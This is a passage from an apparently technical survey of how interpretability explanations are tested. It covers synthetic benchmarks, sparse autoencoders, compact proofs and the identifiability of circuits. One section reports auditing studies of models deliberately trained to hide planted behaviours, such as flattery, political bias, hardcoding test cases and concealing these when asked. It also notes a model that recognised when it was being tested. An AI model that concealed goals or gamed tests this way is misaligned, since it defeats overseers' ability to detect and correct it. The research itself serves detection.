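For attribution maps, Hedström and colleagues had warned that knowing which features matter in an artificial dataset is not the same as knowing which ones the network uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this problem by defining importance through the network's own output. If f(x) is the network's confidence in its label, the importance of part j is

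gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j).

Their images are silhouettes of cartoon birds made of six parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. The training images included birds with missing parts, so the network should handle an image normally when a part is removed. Removing part of an ordinary photograph, by contrast, leaves an image unlike anything the network has seen. The researchers also turned the outlines into time series by recording the distance from the bird's centre to each point on its edge. For tables of numbers, they used three inputs and a formula that determined the label.

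They tested nine attribution methods, though not all on every kind of data. Their main score measures how much a method's map overlaps with the known importance, and a perfect match scores 1. On the silhouettes, every method scored between 0.29 and 0.38. On the time series, RISE, which covers random parts of the input and records the effect, scored highest at 0.52. On the tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98 and the rest scored between 0.56 and 0.78.

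Even with known answers, the ranking of methods depended on how the researchers compared the maps. LIME had the lowest overlap on the silhouettes, but it scored highest (0.93) on a measure of whether relevant regions rank above irrelevant ones. LIME first divides the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background, but it was still wrong about which parts of the bird mattered.

The gradient's success on tables follows almost directly from the definition. For tables, "removing" an input means lowering it by 0.01, and the resulting change in the output is roughly the gradient times 0.01. A different definition could give nearly the opposite answer. The label depends on whether

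0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

exceeds 0.6. Suppose a network computes this sum and x₁ = 1. The first input then contributes 0.5, more than the other two could contribute together. But the sine curve is flat at that point, so lowering x₁ by 0.01 changes the sum by only about 0.00006, and the answer key would list the first input as almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients, measured from a baseline of zero, would give it a score of 0.5. Both answers are accurate, but one is about small changes and the other is about the total contribution.

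The definition for images has a similar gap. If a network can recognise a bird from either its wings or its tail, removing just one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. The framework can certify that a map matches its definition of importance, but people still have to decide whether an explanation should use that definition.

### A high score with the wrong dictionary

Before comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with partly random ones, Korznikov and colleagues tested them on artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. This setup favored the SAEs, because the data had exactly the sparse form that SAEs assume, and the researchers set the dictionary size to 3,200 and the target number of active features to 20.

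Four SAE designs were trained and measured on explained variance, and each true feature was compared with the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary. When all features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

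In real models some features are far more common than others, so the researchers repeated the experiment with feature frequencies ranging from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Explained variance therefore did not reflect how many of the true features each design recovered.

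An SAE can score high with a wrong dictionary partly because common features account for most of the variance. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features supply about 55% of all activations, while the rarest half supply less than 1%, so an SAE that ignored the rarest half would lose almost no explained variance. The SAEs mainly found the most common features.

This does not explain the failures when all features were equally common. Those probably occurred because a large dictionary can approximate a point without containing any of the features that produced it. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to an unrelated point typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35. Using that direction alone removes about an eighth of the squared error (0.35² ≈ 0.12). Repeatedly adding a direction to fit the remaining error, until 20 are in use, can remove most of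 it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it fixes the number of active features for each data point. The other designs are more flexible, which makes it easier for training to find an alternative to the true features.

The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data well without learning a correct dictionary, even when the assumptions behind SAEs hold. It doesn't measure what share of a real model's features an SAE finds. The artificial data may be harder than real activations in one respect, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions. The SAEs that the same researchers trained on Gemma typically used one for every 14, so there was less overlap to disentangle. The artificial data is easier in other respects, since real features may depend on each other or not fit the sparse form at all.

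### Finding a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden problem and another group tries to discover it. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* points out that people cannot replay a game once they know the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce. Researchers have therefore started to use language models as auditors.

Some secrets leave evidence inside the model that is easy to see. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts a state from an intermediate layer into word predictions as though it came from the last layer. In a model whose secret word was "smile", the probability of that word peaked around layers 30 to 37, though the model never output it.

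Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether such evidence helps an investigator. They used three kinds of model, which hid a word, the user's gender, or an instruction encoded in the prompt. The investigator, a smaller language model, generally guessed the secret better when given logit lens and SAE results from ordinary conversations. Results from the original models, before any training on the secret, didn't help, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful information therefore came mainly from what the models had learned about the secret.

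However, when the investigator could ask about the secret directly, methods that used only the model's text did better. The most effective method was writing the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model finish it. This type of method succeeded over 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of secret.

A larger experiment found a similar pattern. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in separate versions of a model with 70 billion weights. One version flattered users, for example, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers planted each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to reveal it, making 56 models in total.

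The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the target, used whatever tool the researchers provided, and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each model and set of tools.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used an auxiliary model to write many opening passages that the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. The effect of interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. For models trained on documents with the weaker method of concealment, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, the same tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone.

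These results depend on the investigator as well as the tool. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, SAEs found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator saw them but asked only general questions about code and missed the cheating. A failed audit therefore does not show that the features were wrong. SAEs did help the investigator find one model's hostility to AI regulation, in 8 of 16 runs compared with 1 of 16 without them, but two methods that used only the model's text each succeeded in 15.

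A successful audit shows that a particular investigator, using a particular tool, found a particular planted behaviour. It doesn't verify an explanation of how the model produces that behaviour, and it can't show that nothing else is hidden. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the investigator may also report a real problem that was in the model from the beginning and get no credit for it.

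### Built networks compared with ordinary ones

The networks built for all these experiments may differ from ordinary ones in ways that matter to the method, and there is direct evidence of this for planted behaviours. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had given extra training on a single narrow subject. They compared each model's activations before and after this training, using only the first five tokens of unrelated web pages. The average difference revealed the subject. When they added this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model produced text about cakes in reply to unrelated requests.

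An investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. If a tool finds a planted behaviour by detecting such a trace, we learn little about behaviours that emerge from a model's ordinary training. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an earlier draft, where their interpretability methods were unrealistically effective on the models that kept a word secret.

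Sheshadri and colleagues responded by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat data during training. Minder and colleagues had found that adding unrelated data removed most of the trace, although it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. Sheshadri and colleagues could not rule out other artefacts. They recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of them best resembles a future model with a real hidden problem. This precaution is sensible, because testing only their document-trained models with the weaker concealment would have made interpretability tools look more useful than they were across the whole set.

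Gupta and colleagues checked more directly whether their transformers were realistic. The weights were distributed similarly to those of an ordinary transformer trained on the same task. When the researchers disabled the components that ACDC had rejected, the change in accuracy was also closer to that in ordinary transformers than the change in compiled ones was. This shows that InterpBench improves on Tracr, but its transformers are all very small and each performs just one task, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components.

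Gupta and colleagues reply that InterpBench still works as a "worst-case analysis", because a method that cannot find the circuit in these small transformers will not give faithful results on the largest language models. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the benchmark a failure test again, since passing would be little evidence that a method works on larger models.

Even failure on a built network is evidence against a method only if that network is at least as easy for the method as an ordinary one, which isn't guaranteed. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their transformers had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the transformers passed every swap. The small gradients could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, and those methods might do better on a network without them. The failure of three SAE designs on artificial data is harder to dismiss,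 since TopK showed the task was possible by recovering nearly every feature from the same data when all features were equally common.

### Success on a practical task

Another option is to work with ordinary models and judge a method by whether it helps do something useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this approach in late 2025, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead track progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. The team argues that even researchers who start from curiosity should eventually validate their results on a proxy task. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probes, and designing new ones only when these fail.

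In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), gave an example from Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could recognise when it was being tested. Adding a simple direction to the model's activations worked better than complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reported that Nanda no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

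A proxy task provides the clear signal of progress that research on explanations has lacked. Success on the task shows that a method helps more than a simpler method does, which is weaker than showing that an explanation is correct. A method can sometimes succeed without explaining anything. In the auditing experiments, the most successful tools got the models to produce more revealing text. Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional tool, which highlighted punctuation whenever the model was wrong, would also pass a test of whether it helps users.

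A correct explanation can also fail a practical test because nobody has found a use for it yet. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised the related objection that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. This is an argument against requiring every project to have a practical goal, but it doesn't provide another way to tell which of the less practical explanations are correct.

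### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

A proof can certify something about an ordinary trained network without a planted answer or a practical task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) note in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input. This takes a lot of computation but no understanding of how the network works. Researchers who do understand the network should be able to prove nearly as much with less computation.

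Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. After studying the weights, they concluded that the network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to most.

To turn this explanation into a proof, they wrote programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the programs use the worst case for accuracy. One program relies on how the network combines information from different positions. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated inputs related to them. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for example by treating attention as depending only on the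 size of each number.

The table gives average results for four of the proofs. The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still need to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Check only simpler inputs | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
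| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than checking every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Because the program calculates the guarantee from the real weights, a wrong explanation can weaken it but cannot make it false. This is a major advantage over tests that a wrong explanation can pass.

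The proof certifies the network's accuracy and is indirect evidence about the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the approach as measuring an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. A tight guarantee from a short proof suggests that the explanation captures real structure in the weights. Gross and colleagues found some support for this, since proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks in which attention really did depend almost entirely on the size of the number. Networks trained on group operations provide a second example, in which a more detailed explanation led to a tighter guarantee without a longer proof.

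But an essentially correct explanation can still yield a weak guarantee. A network contains many small irregularities that mostly cancel out, and researchers may have no short argument for why they cancel. The program must then calculate the guarantee as if they all added up in the worst way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless.

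The problem gets worse with more layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but uses one set of features to reconstruct many layers at once. Let εₗ be the largest possible error after layer l, Kₗ the most by which that layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δₗ the new error the layer introduces. Then

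εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ.

If every layer can magnify errors tenfold and adds a new error of 0.01, the bound after four layers is 0.01 × (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000), or about 11. The real error may be tiny, but the proof cannot rule out one that large. Experiments on a language model with 33 million weights produced a meaningful bound for a single layer but not for the whole model.

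## How many explanations pass every test

Even a short proof that a network is accurate does not rule out that a different explanation would have led to an equally short one. The same is true of the other tests. If many incompatible explanations would pass a test, passing it does little to show which of them is right.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the right data would determine its value. Knowing that two numbers add up to 10 does not identify either of them, however precisely we measure the total. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies this idea to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the criteria in use. In a very small network, researchers can check this by listing every candidate.

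### Every explanation of a very small network

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

They first ran every circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they worked forward from the inputs, looking for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that each unit could be computing. They accepted a reading of the circuit only if every unit's gate was consistent with the gates before it.

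An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have several readings. Suppose two hidden units compute

p = x₁ + x₂ and q = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5),

and the output is 3p − 4q.

| Inputs | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To read p as a logic gate, we have to choose a cutoff above which it counts as "true". A cutoff between 0 and 1 makes p an OR gate, and a cutoff between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The same is true of q, so there are four combinations. If both units are OR gates, they give the same pair of values for the second and third rows, where the outputs differ, so this reading fails. Reading both as AND gates fails because the first and second rows then have the same pair of values but different outputs. The other two combinations work. If p is OR and q is AND, the output is "p and not q". If p is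 AND and q is OR, the output is "q and not p".

The 85 circuits in the researchers' XOR network had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total. This is an undercount because the search did not cover gates spread over several units.

For the second approach, the researchers wrote down two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. They tried to match each algorithm's intermediate gates to every possible group of units and measured interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of state swaps that have the effect the algorithm predicts. After excluding alignments that were narrower versions of others, they found 159 with an IIA of 100%. Both algorithms had perfect alignments, so the swaps could not show which algorithm the network used or which units carried it out.

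These totals probably exaggerate how many different explanations there are. The researchers count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so a circuit with one extra, harmless connection counts as a new explanation. In the example above, both readings are crude versions of a better one, in which p is the number of inputs equal to 1, but a search that allows only logic gates cannot find it. Still, a researcher who had found any one of these explanations would have had a perfect score and no sign that the others existed.

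### Wider networks and networks with more to do

Widening a network could increase the number of explanations by adding places to put an algorithm, or reduce it by leaving most units idle. The researchers repeated both searches on networks trained to compute various logic gates, with hidden layers of two to five units. As the layers widened, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. To keep the search manageable, the researchers considered only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the network, so the true numbers of readings are higher.

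Training networks to compute several gates at once had the opposite effect. In networks with three units per layer, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, then stopped changing detectably. The researchers had expected networks with more gates to compute to use their units more efficiently, leaving less room for alternatives. A language model does far more than four things at once, which might reduce the number of explanations, but it also has vastly more components in which to find alternatives. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

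They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its final layers had only three units each, and they found 3,209 working circuits in this part. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network, which therefore has at least 3,209. All the variety comes from a part that the researchers had made about as small as the XOR network, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

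### Aligning any algorithm with a network

Researchers who study larger networks usually let an alignment combine many units. They use a reversible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations as an equally long list of new variables, some of which stand for a variable in the proposed algorithm. To make a swap, they apply φ to the activations from both runs, copy the relevant variables from one list to the other, and apply the inverse of φ to turn the edited list back into activations.

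In practice φ is nearly always linear, usually a rotation, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task has a perfect alignment with every algorithm for that task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
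- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs φ as a kind of lookup table. For example, a network might add three numbers, and the algorithm might first store the sum of the first two. For each input, φ gives a list in which every variable is a code number for the whole input. There are always enough codes, because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not. Any single code identifies the input and therefore determines every value in the algorithm.

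Suppose a researcher copies the variable for the stored sum from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3. The resulting list mixes codes for two inputs, which never happens in an ordinary run, so whoever constructs φ can choose which activations the list maps back to. The algorithm would output 9 + 3 = 12, so they choose activations from which the rest of the network also outputs 12. Infinitely many activations do this, so each mixed list can have its own and φ remains reversible. The swap then succeeds even if the network never stored 9 anywhere. The same construction works for an algorithm that adds the last two numbers first.

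This would be an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that training could find such a φ from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether it could, using language models. In their task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. The researchers trained a reversible neural network to serve as φ.

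They found alignments with an IIA of 100% for randomly initialized Pythia models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The theorem does not cover these models, because they cannot do the task. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. Probes and the scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had already given misleadingly good results on random networks. IIA had seemed less prone to this problem because it measures the effect of interventions.

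The learned maps did fail one other test. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, IIA was low. A lookup table would fail in the same way. Training also did not always find a perfect alignment. On a task about whether pairs of numbers are equal, one algorithm's IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of φ they used. They attribute this to the map having too little capacity.

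### What a linear alignment assumes

A rotation can't act as a lookup table, because it applies the same formula to every input. A swap can change the activations only along a few fixed directions, and the network's own later layers then have to produce the predicted output. For the 410-million-weight model, the IIA of a linear φ rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only once the model was fully trained.

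Restricting φ to linear functions assumes that the network stores its variables along directions in its activations, so a linear search can miss a correct explanation if some variables are stored another way. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. Allowing non-linear maps can avoid this error but risks accepting almost any algorithm, a trade-off that Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards the linear results but admit that they can't justify that preference formally. They also note that even a linear φ sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that φ had partly learned the task itself.

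Earlier researchers had the same argument about probes. A powerful probe may learn the answer on its own, while a simple one may miss information that is there. According to Sutter and colleagues, nobody found a principled way to choose how powerful a probe should be.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Even a linear intervention can produce the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers change activations along a single direction v. The intervention replaces the activations b from one run with

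b + (v·a − v·b)v,

where a is the activations from another run and v has length 1. To change the output in the intended way, v has to differ between the two runs and has to be able to affect the output. But these two properties can come from unrelated parts of v.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 in one run and −1 in the other, but it does not affect later layers. The second can change the output but is 0 in both runs. The two runs therefore have activations a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). Copying either unit's value from a into b does not change the output, because the first unit is disconnected and the second has the same value in both runs. But replacing b's component along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 with a's turns b into (0, 1), which activates the second unit and changes the output. A researcher might conclude that the diagonal stores the variable, when the intervention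 has instead activated a dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction while studying how GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name. The direction seemed to store the position of the names, but it was in a layer that, according to an earlier analysis, contributes almost nothing to the behaviour. They argue that similar directions probably exist in every layer of this type between two components that exchange information. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that stored the same information, and confirmed this with further experiments.

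To detect the illusion, they remove the part of v that cannot affect the output and repeat the intervention. If most of the effect disappears, they treat the direction as illusory. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this test also rejects directions that both sides consider correct. Several of them had developed the search method that was being criticized.

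Their example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, since replacing its value for x = 1 with its value for x = 5 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But that unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Intervening along the second part alone raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so this test classifies the correct direction as an illusion.

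The example is even worse for the test than Wu and colleagues say. By the same calculation, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected first unit with the dormant second one, keeps two-fifths of the change, so the illusory direction does better than the correct one. Wu and colleagues add that the original code stretches the remaining part of v to length 1. This removes the illusion, although they say it would make the apparent illusion larger. For both directions, the remaining part becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5, and intervening along it gives the full output of 5. Both directions then pass the test, because this network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. Layers in real language models affect the output in many directions, so the example doesn't show how well the test works on those models.

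Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. In the layers where Makelov and colleagues reported illusions, IIA was between 0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 itself gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues would have taken such a low IIA to mean they had found nothing. Makelov and colleagues used a different score, which measures how far the intervention shifts the model's preference from one name towards the other. The reply is persuasive on this point, because a researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected those directions.

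The two sides mostly agree about the mathematics. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a dormant pathway can be described as two parts of a layer whose effects normally cancel. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing x as x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. They regard the cancelling parts as a fact about the network that methods should be able to discover. A dormant pathway may work well for someone who wants to control the network, but it is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know what happens in an ordinary run. A successful intervention doesn't by itself show whether it used a dormant pathway.

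### Equal scores from different dictionaries

An SAE's dictionary of features may not be unique either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often scored nearly as well. In one configuration for Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovered 99.3% of the performance that the model loses when researchers set the layer's activations to zero, while the reference recovered 99.5%. On several other measures, including how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity, the SAEs trained on less data sometimes did better than the reference.

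The researchers then paired each feature with its closest counterpart in the reference SAE. They counted a match only if comparing encoders and comparing decoders gave the same counterpart, and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. These are the percentages of matching features for two types of SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
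| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The threshold is strict. For BatchTopK at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder agreed on a counterpart for 67% of features, but few of these pairs were similar enough to meet the threshold. The two features in a weaker pair could mean quite different things. For example, one feature responded to words about medicine, especially cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematics and code.

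Some of the mismatch may come from incomplete training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once, but with a constant batch size, both can't be true for different amounts of data. If the smaller SAEs had fewer steps, their features may have moved less. The trend in the table also suggests that the dictionaries become more alike with more data. But more data may not be enough to remove the mismatch. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features.

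They also proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features under four conditions. The SAEs must have the same objective, the data must be representative, training must approach the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features (identifiability). Collecting more text helps make the data representative but can't make the features identifiable.

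The dictionaries may still have something in common. Another study cited by Ghosh and colleagues found that the features that change between runs add little to reconstruction, and that groups of these features span similar spaces each time. Claims about such a group could then be reproducible even if claims about its individual features are not.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

A causal claim about a network may depend on assumptions, such as that variables lie along directions, that an intervention doesn't open a dormant pathway, or that a dictionary is unique. In *Position*, a May 2026 paper on causal claims about network internals, Lin and Liu examined whether researchers state such assumptions. None of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a section stating the assumptions under which its causal claims follow.

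This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two people coded the 30 papers from titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year, and an abstract rarely shows whether a paper has a particular section. Neither coder found a dedicated section, but they agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how far the assumptions were disclosed. In a smaller audit that included the main text, one person searched ten papers and found no dedicated section, though six discussed some of their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so neither audit can be used to estimate how common the problem is across the field.

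More interestingly, Lin and Liu found that papers often present a good score as if it established the causal claim. In the smaller audit, five of the ten papers did this outright and three did it with caveats. The other two, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were mainly about how such scores can mislead. In the larger audit, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers did this, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

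Lin and Liu want authors who make a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. For an activation-swapping experiment, authors would have to state that they assume the circuit includes every relevant pathway and the swap doesn't activate a dormant one. Lin and Liu acknowledge that these statements could become boilerplate. A list of assumptions wouldn't make an explanation unique, but readers could use it to decide what to test next.

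### Whether several explanations are a problem

Several explanations of a network can all be correct if they answer different questions or describe it in different amounts of detail. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also gives the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the physical world differently but make identical predictions. One could therefore require only that an explanation help people predict and control the network.

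But explanations that match on every test so far may differ on the next one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a simple example, a network that copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only B. Someone who accepted the first circuit would expect disabling A to break the network, but it would keep working because of B.

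We can't choose between the two circuits by simplicity, because they are equally simple and exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged. A richer set of interventions rules out both. If we set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, and only the circuit with both units predicts every output correctly.

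This is the most hopeful reply to the large counts, especially for circuits tested only by running them on ordinary inputs. But the 159 alignments in the XOR network had already survived swaps. An unrestricted φ can also pass a larger set of swaps, because its construction gives the right answer for every swap between runs. In the example with A and B, we know which interventions to try because we can see both pathways. As *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges, finding the right interventions in a larger network is an open problem, because a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts.

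Another fair objection is that most of the exact counts come from tiny networks with simple tasks. The researchers who ran the XOR experiment accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. The perfect alignments with random Pythia models show that at least one version of the problem occurs in language models.

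### Choosing the questions before the explanation

*The Dead Salmons* proposes that researchers specify three things before they look for an explanation:

- **The questions** it should answer, and how much weight each has. A question might be what the network would output if someone set a certain unit to zero.
- **The admissible explanations**, such as all circuits or all linear alignments with a given algorithm.
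- **The error measure**, which compares the explanation's answer to each question with the network's real answer.

The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D is the error measure. The best explanation is the admissible one with the lowest error. If there is exactly one, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore, the explanation is identifiable. If several tie, they should report all of them instead of whichever one their method happened to find. If even the lowest error is high, none of the admissible explanations is adequate.

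Many existing scores fit this scheme. IIA is 1 − L when the questions are swaps, the admissible explanations are alignments, and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The scheme also separates two remedies for ties between explanations. Researchers can restrict the admissible set if the ties arise because it is too flexible, as with an unrestricted φ, or ask more questions if the ties arise because the network has redundant pathways. If at least one admissible explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can remove perfect explanations but not create new ones. Otherwise, new questions can change which explanation is best.

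Under this proposal, a network has no single correct explanation, but there can be an objectively best answer to a stated set of questions. Someone who believes that a network really implements one algorithm could also use the scheme, since they would need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

Researchers can still choose questions that suit a favourite explanation, or admit so few candidates that only one can pass, but the scheme requires them to report these choices so that readers can recognise them as assumptions. Deciding whether an explanation is identifiable can also be harder than finding it. Researchers could list every circuit in the XOR network, but in a language model they may find one explanation that fits and have no practical way to search for others.

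## When a set of necessary conditions becomes a definition

Researchers who cannot list every rival explanation of a language model might still hope to eliminate the wrong ones test by test. If the tests are sound, correct explanations always survive. In an infinite sequence of sound tests, the explanations that survive every test are exactly the correct ones if and only if every wrong explanation fails at least one test.

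Adding more tests does not guarantee this. If a wrong method passes a randomisation test on one photograph, it will probably pass the same test on the next million.

Even if every wrong explanation eventually fails a test, a finite number of tests may not eliminate them all. Suppose the candidates are all the real numbers from 0 upwards, the correct one is 0, and test n rejects any number greater than 1/n. Every wrong number eventually fails, but infinitely many remain after any finite number of tests. The remaining numbers do get closer to 0, but the remaining explanations need not get closer to the correct one, since two that have passed the same thousand tests can still describe quite different algorithms.

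### Conditions that leave only the sine function

Suppose we try to pick out the sine function by listing facts about it:

f(−x) = −f(x), f(x + 2π) = f(x), f(π − x) = f(x).

Sine satisfies all three conditions, but so does the function that is zero everywhere. Adding the condition f(π/2) = 1 rules out the zero function but not sin³ x or −sin 3x. These still differ from sine: at π/6, sine equals 1/2, sin³ x equals 1/8, and −sin 3x equals −1.

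We could add f(π/6) = 1/2 to get rid of both. But for any number c, the function

sin x + c sin x (1 − sin²x)(1 − 4 sin²x)

passes all five tests, and if c is large it looks nothing like sine. Whenever we add another value to the list, we can add another factor to this formula. No finite list of values, together with the three symmetries, will ever leave only sine.

Three other conditions do much better:

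f″(x) = −f(x), f(0) = 0, f′(0) = 1.

The first condition leaves only functions of the form a sin x + b cos x. The second makes b zero, and the third makes a equal to 1. Each condition is necessary but not sufficient on its own. Only sine satisfies all three, so together they define it.

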